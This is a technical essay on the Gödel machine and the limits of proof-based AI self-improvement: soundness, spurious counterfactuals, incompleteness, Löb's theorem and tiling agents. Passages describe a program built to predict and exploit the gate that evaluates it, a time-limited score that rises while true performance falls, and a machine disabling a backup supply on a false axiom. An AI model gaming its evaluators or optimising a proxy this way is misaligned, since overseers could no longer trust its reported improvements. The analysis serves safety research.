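Consistency is enough in the special case where the machine and its environment are deterministic and A contains true axioms that describe both completely. A can then settle the comparison by calculating the two totals step by step. If $W > C$ were false, this calculation would prove that it is false, and a consistent A could not also prove $W > C$. The argument still depends on the truth of the axioms used in the calculation.

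Theorem 4.1 becomes correct if its second premise is that A is sound, or at least that every target theorem provable in A is true. The conclusion then follows directly from the target theorem. The theorem's only remaining content is the observation that "continue unchanged" includes later rewrites, which is correct and answers the objection that the machine is greedy.

The new premise is harder to check. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, a machine considering a change to its code cannot affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. The guarantee is therefore one that a person may believe about the machine if they trust A. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes such an agent's prior probabilities as arbitrary and concludes that the agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical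 calculations.

An inconsistent A can approve any rewrite, because `check()` does not look for a proof of the reverse inequality. A programmer who strengthens A to make more rewrites provable risks making it inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe this dilemma for agents they compare to Gödel machines. A reasoning system that is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may let the agent make obviously bad changes to itself, while one that is too weak prevents even obviously good changes.

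### The relaxed version

If the target theorem uses $\geq$ instead of $>$, Theorem 4.1 implies only that starting the present *switchprog* is at least as good as waiting. Everything above about soundness and the initial searcher still applies.

The relaxed version makes some proofs easier. For *keep*, a proof of the strict version must show that the new solver earns its higher income for at least one step before the next rewrite, while a proof of the relaxed version need only show that the machine never falls behind. Schmidhuber uses the relaxed version for his agent with the empty fridge. The strict version would also work there, because leaving for the supermarket now is strictly better for tonight and no worse for later, so the total is strictly higher.

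The drawback is that the relaxed machine may also make pointless changes. If the axioms imply that no program can earn more than 1 unit per step, deleting the searcher leaves the total at 900, so the machine may delete it. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine looks for a short route through a graph, and its only reward, received at the end of its life, is 1 divided by the length of the best route found. Once it has proved that its route is the shortest possible, it could spend the rest of its life rewriting itself back and forth between two versions.

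Changes that look neutral are also more exposed to gaps in the axioms. Suppose the axioms wrongly describe a machine's main power supply as perfectly reliable. They then imply that disconnecting the backup supply does no harm, so the relaxed machine may disconnect it. A strict machine would do so only if it could also prove some benefit.

### Comparing an action with one that will not happen

The machine's code determines whether *switchbit* will be 1 or 0 at $t_1$, so the target theorem always compares something that will happen with something that will not. This kind of comparison causes problems for other agents that act on proofs.

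*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with $x > y$, and otherwise it takes the ten.

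Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The second half looks false, but in formal logic "if Q then R" is true whenever Q is false. An agent that takes the five makes it true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, given enough time, and takes the five.
2. It therefore gets 5, and "it takes the ten" is false, so both halves of P are true.
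3. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P has a proof, then P" also proves P.

So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the five. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thought does not correct it, because the agent's action makes the statement true.

A target theorem built from such conditionals would be just as unsafe. If A could prove that *switchbit* will be 1, it could also prove "if *switchbit* is 0, the reward is 0", and the machine might approve a harmful rewrite.

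Schmidhuber's target theorem applies $u$ directly to a state with one bit replaced, whether or not the machine ever enters that state, instead of using an "if" statement. A proof that the bit will be 1 therefore does not change the reward that would follow from a 0, just as knowing that someone will ask a calculator for 7 × 8 does not change the value of 7 × 9. Causation researchers call such a replacement an intervention. A later forum post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, similarly proposes that the agent in the five-and-ten problem reason about a constructed agent that makes the other choice, instead of about itself. Its author had not yet tried the idea in a theorem prover.

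Replacing a bit therefore avoids the spurious proof only if the axioms define what follows from the altered state. Schmidhuber's sample hardware axiom does not, because it relates the contents of storage at steps $t$ and $t+1$ in the machine's actual history, where the altered state may not occur. A must include the transition function $F$ as a rule for every possible state. If a programmer instead allowed proofs to start from the assumption "*switchbit* is 0 at $t_1$" and apply the ordinary axioms, any proof that the bit will be 1 would contradict the assumption, and the spurious proof would be possible again. Schmidhuber writes that the calculus "should permit" the replacement, but gives no axioms for it.

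Probabilities need the same care, because $u$ is a conditional expectation. The probability of R given Q is the probability of both divided by the probability of Q. If the machine assigns Q probability 0, this is 0/0, which is undefined. The distribution $\mu$ must therefore specify directly how the environment would respond to each state.

Adding a little uncertainty about the machine's own behaviour makes the division possible but can give absurd results. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. When it considers that action, it concludes that taking it would mean being damaged and paying a large sum for a reset. A Gödel machine on unreliable hardware could make a similar mistake. A *switchbit* of 0 beside a finished proof is evidence of a memory fault, which could make "do not switch" look worse than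 it is.

The rest of the state also poses a problem, because at $t_1$ the machine is inside `check()`, waiting for the clock. In Schmidhuber's description, `check()` then starts *switchprog* without testing the bit again. If we take this description literally, changing the bit to 0 would make no difference. Both sides of the target theorem would then be equal whenever the machine was about to act on it, so the strict version would be false for every rewrite.

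The relaxed version would be true for every rewrite, however harmful, and A might even prove it by the five-and-ten argument. If A proves the relaxed theorem early enough, the machine will be inside `check()` at $t_1$, the two sides will be equal, and the theorem will be true. A then proves it by Löb's theorem. To fix this, `check()` must read the bit after $t_1$ and return to the search if it is 0, which is clearly what Schmidhuber means by "keep searching".

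Even with these repairs, the replacement changes one machine and holds the environment fixed. Suppose two identical Gödel machines each expect 10 units of utility, and each can switch to a rewrite that would add 3 units to its own total and take 5 from the other's. Switching gains a machine 3 units whatever the other does, so the target theorem is true for both. Both switch, and each ends with 8 units instead of the 10 it would have kept if both had refused. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its copy's choice as fixed. The target theorem treats it as fixed, so the "global" optimality in Theorem 4.1 does not cover what both machines could achieve by refusing.

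### A version for introspective language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, claim to transfer Theorem 4.1 to what they call introspective self-improvement programs, which they offer as a model of what a language model would need to keep improving itself. Such a program contains a complete description of its own code. It simulates that code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the record of the simulation and outputs a modified version, which runs next.

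To obtain the guarantee, they replace two parts. The evaluator becomes a proof checker that accepts a change only if the record contains a proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem and $t_1$ has not yet passed. The part that proposes changes becomes Schmidhuber's proof searcher. They then argue that the resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, and conclude that it is a Gödel machine in a different architecture. The guarantee therefore comes from the proofs, and introspection alone does not provide it. A language model that judged its changes by simulation or test scores would not have this guarantee.

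The first assumption is that A is consistent. Zhang and colleagues write that consistency turns the proof into "a true utility comparison", a claim with the same gap as Schmidhuber's argument. They also assume that A describes the whole system. For a language model, A would have to cover billions of weights, and a proof would have to predict how new weights would behave. The seL4 proof was long, but it could start from a precise specification, which a language model lacks.

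The equivalence also depends on a perfect simulation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the program and the Gödel machine receive the same inputs, but the environment's next input may depend on an action that the program has simulated but not taken. Their definition of equivalence compares code and behaviour without counting hardware steps, whereas the utility function counts every step. If simulating one step takes ten, a machine with 900 steps left can simulate only 90. A target theorem about the original machine may then be false for the machine that simulates it.

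They add that introspection survives every rewrite along a "viable" sequence. This is largely true by definition, because they call a sequence viable only if every program in it before the last is introspective. It does not show that rewrites approved by proof preserve introspection. In the 900-step example, the machine with the slow searcher has a true target theorem for *drop*, which deletes the machinery an introspective program would need.

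In the paper's main text, Zhang and colleagues write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and only approaches it as the simulation gets longer, but in the appendix they claim global optimality for every rewrite and any length of simulation. These claims are consistent only if the main text concerns programs that judge changes by simulation alone. Such programs are much closer to current language models.

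Zhang and colleagues do not claim that current models meet their conditions. They found no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in a model's context window. In the studies they review, models' knowledge of themselves is partial, and their attempts to correct their own reasoning sometimes make it worse.

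## Improvements that cannot be proved

A Gödel machine can accept a bad rewrite if its axiom system A proves something false. It can also miss a good rewrite because A cannot prove something true, even if every axiom is true. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if A is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute, and the value of a rewrite can depend on one of them.

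Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove. He also writes that one can construct environments and utility functions in which the machine never proves a target theorem. He answers "Not at all" to the question of whether undecidability is a problem, because the machine will "simply ignore" unprovable improvements.

Ignoring improvements that cannot be proved keeps harmful rewrites out, but it favors the initial solver, which nobody had to prove was any good. Suppose the formal system A cannot prove which of two solvers, X and Y, earns more. The machine then keeps whichever one it starts with, even if the other earns ten times as much. Incompleteness therefore does not make the machine accept harmful rewrites, but it may make the machine miss a great deal of reward.

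### A ticket that the machine will not buy

The machine in the previous section had a false axiom and bought a worthless ticket, but even a machine whose axioms are all true can turn down a valuable one. Suppose again that the machine has 900 steps left and earns 1 unit per step. A ticket costs 100 units and pays 1,000 before the machine's life ends if G is true, and nothing otherwise. G is Gödel's statement for the machine's axiom system, A, and is equivalent to "A has no proof of G". The axioms describe these terms correctly, buying the ticket is the only possible rewrite, and the offer is open only now.

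Since A is consistent, it has no proof of G, so G is true and the ticket pays. A machine that bought it would end with 1,800 units instead of 900. But buying a ticket that did not pay would leave the machine with 800, so a proof of the target theorem would also prove that the ticket pays, and therefore that G is true. A has no such proof, so the machine does not buy the ticket and ends with 900 units.

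The programmer could add G to the axioms, and the machine would then buy this ticket. But the enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, and the machine would refuse a ticket on that statement. As *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) puts it, resolving the gap at one level only relocates it. The machine also cannot add G by itself, because the addition would be useful only because it leads to buying the ticket, and A cannot prove that buying the ticket is useful.

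### Rice's theorem and the length of a life

Ordinary software runs into a limit related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, no program can decide for every other program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A behavioural property, such as sorting every list correctly, depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how it is written.

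Suppose a machine's solver sorts lists, and a candidate replacement is much faster. Given a list of $n$ numbers, however, the replacement also runs another program, *a*, for $n$ steps, and returns the list unsorted if *a* halts within those steps. The replacement therefore sorts every list correctly only if *a* never halts.

If a sound A could prove that the replacement sorts every list whenever that is true, anyone could find out whether *a* halts by running *a* while listing the theorems of A. Either *a* would halt or that theorem would appear. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. So there is some *a* that never halts, for which the replacement sorts every list but A cannot prove it.

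Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This reply fully succeeds in some cases. If the axioms imply that the machine will never receive a list of more than 1,000 numbers, it only has to check whether *a* halts within 1,000 steps, which it can do by running *a* for that long. It can even correctly accept a replacement whose *a* halts at step 5,000.

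But suppose the machine has $10^{12}$ steps left and may receive lists of up to $10^{11}$ numbers. Running *a* for long enough would then use a tenth of its remaining life, which may be more than the faster sorter would save. An analysis of *a*'s code might give a shorter proof, but there is no general method for finding one. In cases like this, because the machine's life is finite, A must be able to prove the result in time.

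The reply also does not resolve the ticket example. That machine had only 900 steps left and still could not prove the target theorem, because the payment depended on a statement about all numbers. A short life limits what the machine will do and observe, but its environment may still depend on such a statement.

### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. For some of these functions, the faster program takes at most the square root of the slower one's time on large enough inputs. Where one program takes $10^{12}$ steps, another takes at most $10^6$, and on large enough inputs a third takes at most the square root of the second's time.

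Suppose a machine earns reward by computing a function $f$ of this kind, and its solver is HSEARCH, Hutter's fixed searcher, using the same axioms A. Hutter's theorem implies that HSEARCH takes at most a constant factor longer, plus an additive constant, than any program that *provably* computes $f$. Blum's theorem implies that some program $q$ computes $f$ in at most the square root of HSEARCH's time on large inputs, where this gap exceeds any constant factor. The correctness of $q$ therefore cannot be proved from A, even though $q$ always gives the right answer.

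Hutter writes that his algorithm avoids Blum's theorem "by ignoring programs without correctness proof", which is also Schmidhuber's policy. The machine's finite life is a good defence here, because the finitely many inputs on which $q$ need not be faster may include every input the machine will ever receive. Blum also constructed his functions specially to have this property.

### Proofs that exist but do not fit

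Besides the limit in principle, Schmidhuber notes that a realistic machine faces a practical limit, because it cannot profit from improvements it cannot prove within its time and storage. A variation on Gödel's statement shows how the two limits differ. Let H be equivalent to "A has no proof of H shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols". If A had such a proof, H would be false, but a sound A proves nothing false, so H is true.

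Unlike G, H has a proof. Only finitely many strings are shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols, and A can check each one and confirm that none of them proves H. Any proof of H must therefore have at least $10^{100}$ symbols. If the ticket depended on H instead of G, the target theorem would be provable, but a machine that wrote $10^{15}$ symbols per second would need about $3 \times 10^{77}$ years to write the proof. Using `delete-theorem` would save storage but would not shorten that time.

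Prime numbers provide a less artificial example. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for primes that is always correct if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, is true. A machine that will only test numbers of up to 300 digits does not need the conjecture, because it only has to prove that the test works on those numbers. If the test does work on them, a proof exists in the axiom system A, since each case can be checked by calculation. But there are about $10^{300}$ cases, so the machine cannot adopt the test unless it finds a much shorter proof.

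Faster hardware or a better searcher may make it feasible to find an existing proof, but proving a statement like G requires a new axiom. A new axiom can also shorten proofs enormously. The argument above that H is true takes three sentences, but it assumes that A is sound, which A cannot prove.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

The examples so far concern gates that require a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers any automatic gate, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer, that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. In the paper, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only updates that raise the score, and *complete* if it accepts every update that raises it.

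No gate is both. To show this, Moser and colleagues start with a program $p$ that outputs 0, and so scores 0. They then construct a candidate, $q$, that runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$ and does the opposite of what the gate's decision calls for:

- If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0. Its score is 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1. Its score is 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

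Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program compute with its own text, ensures that $q$ exists. Moser and colleagues regard $q$ as the formal counterpart of an AI system that has learned to predict its evaluator and exploits the prediction.

Several obvious remedies fail. A gate that flips coins and errs with probability at most one third is no better, because an ordinary program could try all its possible coin flips and take the majority decision. Keeping the gate's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists. Asking only for *some* improvement from a list that contains one doesn't help either, because the list can consist of copies of $p$ and one candidate that outputs 1 unless the searcher picks it.

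Moser and colleagues say that the ingredients of their proofs are classical. They describe their result for a gate that judges one candidate at a time as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the explicit construction of $q$, the extension to searching a list, and an account of which restrictions restore the guarantees.

The Gödel machine has been presented as the standard example of a gate that gives up completeness to keep soundness. Suppose such a gate searches for a proof for a million steps and rejects the candidate if it finds none. Let $q$ be a candidate that runs this gate on itself and outputs 1, the better result, only if the gate rejects it. A sound gate cannot accept $q$, because $q$ would then not be an improvement, so it rejects $q$, which then outputs 1. One can prove that $q$ is an improvement by running it and recording the result, but running $q$ includes running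 the million-step search. A gate with ten million steps might find this proof, but it would wrongly reject another candidate that runs the larger gate in the same way.

A longer search will still miss some improvements, because a program can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones. It can list the provable ones by going through all proofs in order and writing down each improvement they establish. Suppose a program could also list every true improvement and no false ones, and let $q$ be a program that outputs 1 immediately. Replacing $p$ with $q$ is an improvement exactly when $p$ never outputs 1. One could then run $p$ and watch the list until either $p$ outputs 1 or the replacement appears. This would determine for any $p$ whether it ever outputs 1, which Turing proved no program can do.

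The proof requirement must therefore exclude at least one true improvement. If it excluded only finitely many, a programmer could complete the list of accepted improvements by adding them by hand, so it must exclude infinitely many. Moser and colleagues assume here that the proof system is sound, which the programmer has to ensure.

In these cases, the difficulty is proving that the *old* program never succeeds. The target theorem poses a similar difficulty, since the machine needs an upper bound on the utility its current software would still gain. But the score that Moser and colleagues use ignores time, while a Gödel machine's utility function usually counts it. If a new solver answers at once and the old one has not answered after a million steps, the machine may be able to prove that switching gives higher utility without determining whether the old solver would ever answer.

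### What a time limit restores and what it hides

The guarantees hold again if the gate uses a score that it can calculate. Moser and colleagues limit each evaluation to $T$ steps and allow a finite number of candidates, each generated within a fixed time. The gate runs the current program and every candidate for at most $T$ steps, then accepts the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. It always halts, accepts only improvements in this bounded score, and finds an improvement if the candidates include one. The candidate that reverses the gate's decision no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate. That takes more than $T$ steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

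However, the guarantee covers only the bounded score. In another of their constructions, each program faces $2k$ tasks, and a success counts towards the bounded score only if it comes within the time limit. For $k = 3$, the successive programs are:

| Program | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
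| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update turns two slow successes into one fast success and one failure, and the gate accepts every update. After $k$ updates, the bounded score has risen from 0 to $k$, but the true score has halved from $2k$ to $k$. The example involves no attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

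A Gödel machine whose utility function counted slow successes would reject these updates, because their target theorems would be false. If its utility function had the same time limit as the gate, it could prove each update useful and would make all three.

### Why rewriting the prover does not help

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that a Gödel machine cannot escape these limits by improving its own proof searcher. Lu treats everything that can change, including the solver, the evaluator and the procedure for making improvements, as one state. If the machine computes every change from a given set of information sources, a single fixed program with the same sources can simulate the entire process. Self-revision therefore cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use those sources.

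Lu applies this directly to Gödel machines, because the proposed program and the proof searcher are both part of the machine's state. A fixed program can therefore list every rewrite the machine could ever accept, including those accepted by later versions of its prover. If every version is sound, together they still miss infinitely many true improvements.

This result does not limit practical progress. In one of Lu's examples, an agent stores a growing table of answers and replies faster and faster, but it never becomes able to solve a problem that was out of reach in principle. The result also does not cover new information from outside. If a mathematician gives the machine a new axiom, it may prove things that it could not have proved by rewriting itself.

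### Whether people are better placed

Schmidhuber also replies that people share the machine's limits. If there is no provably good way to rewrite the initial software, he writes, "then humans will not find one either". This is true of proofs from the machine's axioms A, because nobody can find a proof that does not exist. But people can adopt new axioms, and they often adopt improvements without any proof.

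A programmer may replace a subroutine because the new one passed the tests and ran faster for a month. Schmidhuber's learners of the 1990s worked similarly, keeping changes that measured reward seemed to support. He calls the Gödel machine "theoretically much more powerful" than that procedure, which does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes. Unlike a Gödel machine, however, the older procedure could keep a useful change that nobody could prove useful.

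Hutter offers a better defence of the proof requirement. For well-specified problems, such as calculating the digits of π, people usually prove their algorithms correct, so requiring a proof is a minor restriction. This defence applies to a sorting routine, but not to most decisions of an agent in an environment that nobody has fully described.

These results do not show that people can decide what no program can. Moser and colleagues exclude human reviewers from their theorems by assuming that a gate that consults a person is not a computable procedure that always halts. If a computer could simulate a reviewer who always reached a decision, the theorems would apply to that reviewer too. Lu also warns that undecidability results do not show that humans are necessary. People have a more modest advantage over a Gödel machine, which is that they miss fewer good changes by accepting some bad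 ones.

An experiment by Lu measures the possible downside of requiring certainty. A learner asks a teacher yes-or-no questions to learn a simple rule, and must decide when it can do without the teacher. In one condition, 99 percent of the inputs came from a quarter of the possible inputs, and 1 percent from the whole range. Under a statistical stopping rule, the learner stopped using the teacher once it had answered a fresh batch of 252 questions without a mistake. Under an exact stopping rule, it kept the teacher until the teacher's answers determined the correct answer to every possible question.

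Over 600 tasks, with the same limit on the number of questions used for learning, the statistical rule dismissed the teacher in 90.67 percent of cases and the exact rule in 4.83 percent. The exact rule usually failed to do so because rare but necessary inputs had not come up. After a statistical dismissal, the error averaged 0.335 percent and never exceeded the 2 percent target. But the statistical rule needed about 953 answers on average, including those used for testing, against 47 for the exact rule. A learner that knew in advance which inputs it needed for certainty reached it every time, after 12 questions on average, far fewer than the statistical rule needed. However, these were small artificial tasks, and the designer could supply that knowledge exactly.

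### How far probability axioms can go

A Gödel machine can use evidence too, because its target theorem is about *expected* utility. In the earlier example of a lever with unknown odds, two rewarded presses were enough to prove that the machine should switch, even though every later press might have failed.

Randomness can also replace a missing proof. In 1980 Michael Rabin published a version of Miller's prime test that uses random numbers and does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis. A composite number passes each round with probability at most one quarter, so it passes twenty rounds less than once in $10^{12}$ times. A machine with a reliable source of random bits could prove that the expected loss from such errors is tiny and install the test.

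The standard axioms of probability do not help with uncertainty about mathematics itself, because they give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Many mathematicians are confident of the Riemann hypothesis, partly because computers have checked more than ten trillion cases. Under these axioms, however, the hypothesis has a probability of either 1 or 0. A Gödel machine that uses them could not assign it 99 percent on that evidence, and it cannot prove which of the two values is correct.

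The same difficulty affects a rewrite that installs a large neural network. The network's weights fix its answer to every task, but no short proof shows which answers are right. The programmer might add an axiom that every new program's success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that test results could count as evidence. But the machine's existing axioms, A, also describe what programs do. For a program that never outputs anything, A implies a success rate of 0, while the new axiom implies an expected rate of one half. The machine could prove any target theorem from this contradiction.

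Restricting the axiom to programs whose success rate cannot be derived in A does not solve the problem. To apply the restricted axiom, the machine would have to prove that some statement has no proof in A. Since an inconsistent system proves every statement, this would prove A consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The programmer would need a different theory of uncertainty, one that covers the results of calculations the machine has not yet carried out.

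Another option is to prove something about the testing procedure instead of proving that each rewrite is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept an update when a statistical test supports it, and divide a fixed allowance for error among all the tests. With a total allowance of 5 percent, the first test might get 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on. If the tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement stays below 5 percent. Later updates must meet a stricter standard, so the system must either collect more evidence for each one or miss more of the good ones.

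## Whether the machine can trust a rewritten proof searcher

When a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, the new searcher will approve later rewrites. The target theorem compares total reward over the rest of the machine's life, so a proof has to cover those rewrites before anyone knows what they are.

Suppose the present searcher can test 1,000 more proof techniques before the machine's life ends. A candidate rewrite installs a faster searcher, with the same axioms and the same `check()`, that can test 2,000. The extra techniques might lead to a valuable new solver. The machine cannot list the programs they will propose, because finding out would mean running them. It needs a general argument, and the obvious one has four steps:

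1. The new searcher starts a program only after proving its target theorem from A.
2. Whatever A proves is true.
3. Every program that the new searcher starts is therefore an improvement.
4. A searcher that finds more improvements is worth installing.

A programmer who believes A is sound can accept this, but the machine has to derive it from A, and step 2 is a statement about A itself.

### Löb's theorem

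Let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "A proves $\varphi$", which Gödel's coding turns into a statement of arithmetic. To apply step 2 to a statement $\varphi$, the machine needs $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if A proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then A proves $\varphi$.

If A can prove $\varphi$, it can trivially prove the conditional "if A proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". By Löb's theorem, A can prove this conditional, which states that its proof of $\varphi$ can be trusted, only if it can prove $\varphi$.

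The argument uses three facts, which hold for any A with enough arithmetic to reason by induction about its own proofs. If A proves $\varphi$, it also proves $\Box\varphi$, because it can check the proof by calculation. A proves that modus ponens preserves provability, so $\Box(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)$ and $\Box\varphi$ give $\Box\psi$. A also proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$. Gödel's coding then supplies a statement L that is equivalent to "if A proves L, then $\varphi$". Assuming that A proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, it can reason as follows:

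```
1.   L is equivalent to (□L → φ)     construction of L
2.   □L → □(□L → φ)                  from 1
3.   □L → (□□L → □φ)                 from 2, modus ponens
4.   □L → □□L                        provability is provable
5.   □L → □φ                         from 3, 4
6.   □φ → φ                          assumption
7.   □L → φ                          from 5, 6
8.   L                               from 1, 7
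9.   □L                              from 8, by checking the proof
10.  φ                               from 7, 9
```

If $\varphi$ is 0 = 1, the assumption in line 6 amounts to "A does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(A). So if A proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as a special case of Löb's.

The machine needs to trust only the target theorems of A, not every theorem, but this restriction doesn't help. Let *idle* be a program that does nothing for the rest of the machine's life. If A proved in general that the new searcher's approvals are correct, it would also prove "if A proves that *idle* is an improvement, then *idle* is an improvement". By Löb's theorem, A would then prove that *idle* is an improvement, and so approve it.

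### Trusting only short proofs

A machine with a finite lifetime only has to trust proofs short enough to write within that lifetime. Let $\Box_k\varphi$ mean that A has a proof of $\varphi$ with at most $k$ symbols. For any particular $\varphi$ and $k$, A proves $\Box_k\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, because it can check every string of up to $k$ symbols. If one of them proves $\varphi$, the conditional follows from $\varphi$. If none does, $\Box_k\varphi$ is false and the conditional holds trivially.

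Checking all the strings takes a lot of computation, since their number grows exponentially with $k$. The machine could instead check only the proofs that the new searcher would produce, but then it would have to do the new searcher's work before installing it.

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limits on proof length. Roughly, if a single argument shows, for every large limit $k$, that a proof within the limit would make a statement true, then A proves the statement for all large $k$. A machine with a finite lifetime can therefore trust a rewritten proof searcher case by case, but the finite lifetime doesn't give it a general argument that takes little computation.

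Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof that both will. A proof of "both cooperate" would then make both cooperate. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "both cooperate". Critch found that this kind of cooperation does not depend much on how the other program is written. It works because finding the proof makes the statement true, whereas a proof that *idle* is useful would not make *idle* useful.

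### Tiling agents and the Gödel machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only after proving that an action achieves a goal. A design *tiles* if an agent can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another in turn. The Löbian obstacle arises when parent and successor use the same axioms, because the parent then needs $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ to show that the successor's actions achieve the goal.

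The parent could avoid the problem by working out everything the successor will do, but then the successor could not be much better at finding good actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required a tiling result to allow for actions that the parent cannot predict. They named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee what smarter minds will do. One can expect a stronger chess player to win without being able to predict that player's moves.

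*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists this as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents, alongside logical uncertainty, decision theory and realistic world-models.

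Their 2014 paper connects the obstacle to the Gödel machine directly. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a *fallback policy*, which it follows by default, and a *suggester*, which proposes other actions. The agent takes a suggested action only with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. To approve a successor built in the same way, the agent has to prove three things:

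1. The action installs the successor, so its expected utility is that of the successor's future choices.
2. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the agent's own.
3. The successor's actual choices are at least as good as its fallback policy.

The agent can establish the first two from its knowledge of the code and the environment. For the third, it can show that the successor either follows its fallback policy or has a proof that some other action is at least as good. To conclude from the proof that the action is in fact at least as good, the agent must again trust the successor's axioms.

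A Gödel machine fits this description if its fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine and keep searching. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it meets the same obstacle when it considers a successor with the same axioms. They also find a difficulty in proving that switching is strictly better, because the proof needs an upper limit on what the machine would earn by continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove that A is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its present searcher will find a contradiction. The searcher could then use the contradiction to approve any program, perhaps the best one possible, which no rewrite could improve on.

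However, they show only that their own argument fails for a Gödel machine, and other proofs may succeed. The proof in the earlier lever example succeeds because it relies only on the ceiling on reward and the delay before any other program could start. Even if the old searcher found a contradiction and approved the best possible program, the machine could not make up the reward it had lost by then.

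### Schmidhuber's collapse of the meta-levels

Schmidhuber writes that proving a target theorem automatically proves that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. He concludes that all the system's "meta-levels", the rules for changing other rules, collapse into one.

He is right that the inequality covers the effects of later rewrites. If the faster searcher installed *idle* 300 steps after the switch, the lost reward would lower the left side of the target theorem. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate theorem for each later rewrite.

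Theorem 4.1 applies only after the machine has proved the inequality, and the Löbian obstacle may prevent it from doing so. The theorem can therefore hold even if the obstacle keeps the machine from adopting the faster searchers that Schmidhuber relies on to remove huge constant slowdowns.

A contributor to the forum discussion *AI reflection problem* points out that Schmidhuber's machine replaces its whole source code without treating its proof verifier separately. The target theorem does not single out the verifier, but if the new code contains one, the proof must still account for the programs that the verifier will accept.

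### Rewrites that need no trust

The lever program avoids the obstacle because it never searches for another proof. The machine can predict everything the program will do, so there are no later approvals to trust.

Even doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, as in the earlier example, can do harm. The new searcher may approve exactly the same programs as the old one, but it approves them sooner. If A can prove a false target theorem, installing the harmful program 200 steps earlier means 200 more steps of harm. To prove that making the same rewrites sooner is better, the machine would have to know that they are improvements, which brings back step 2.

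It can get around this by giving the saved time to the solver. Suppose 900 steps remain, shared equally between the solver and the searcher, and the solver earns 1 unit for each of its steps. A searcher that runs twice as fast needs 225 steps for the work that now takes 450. The rewrite gives the other 225 steps to the solver, and delays any approved program until the step when the old software would have started it. If no program is approved, the machine earns 675 units instead of 450, minus any units lost to installation. If a program is approved, it starts at the same step with or without the rewrite, so its quality doesn't affect the comparison.

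The machine then has to prove only that the two searchers make the same decisions. This is still hard because proof techniques can read the clock and the solver's stored data, both of which may differ after the change. The rewrite also loses much of the benefit of a faster searcher, since it never reaches a technique the old one would not have reached.

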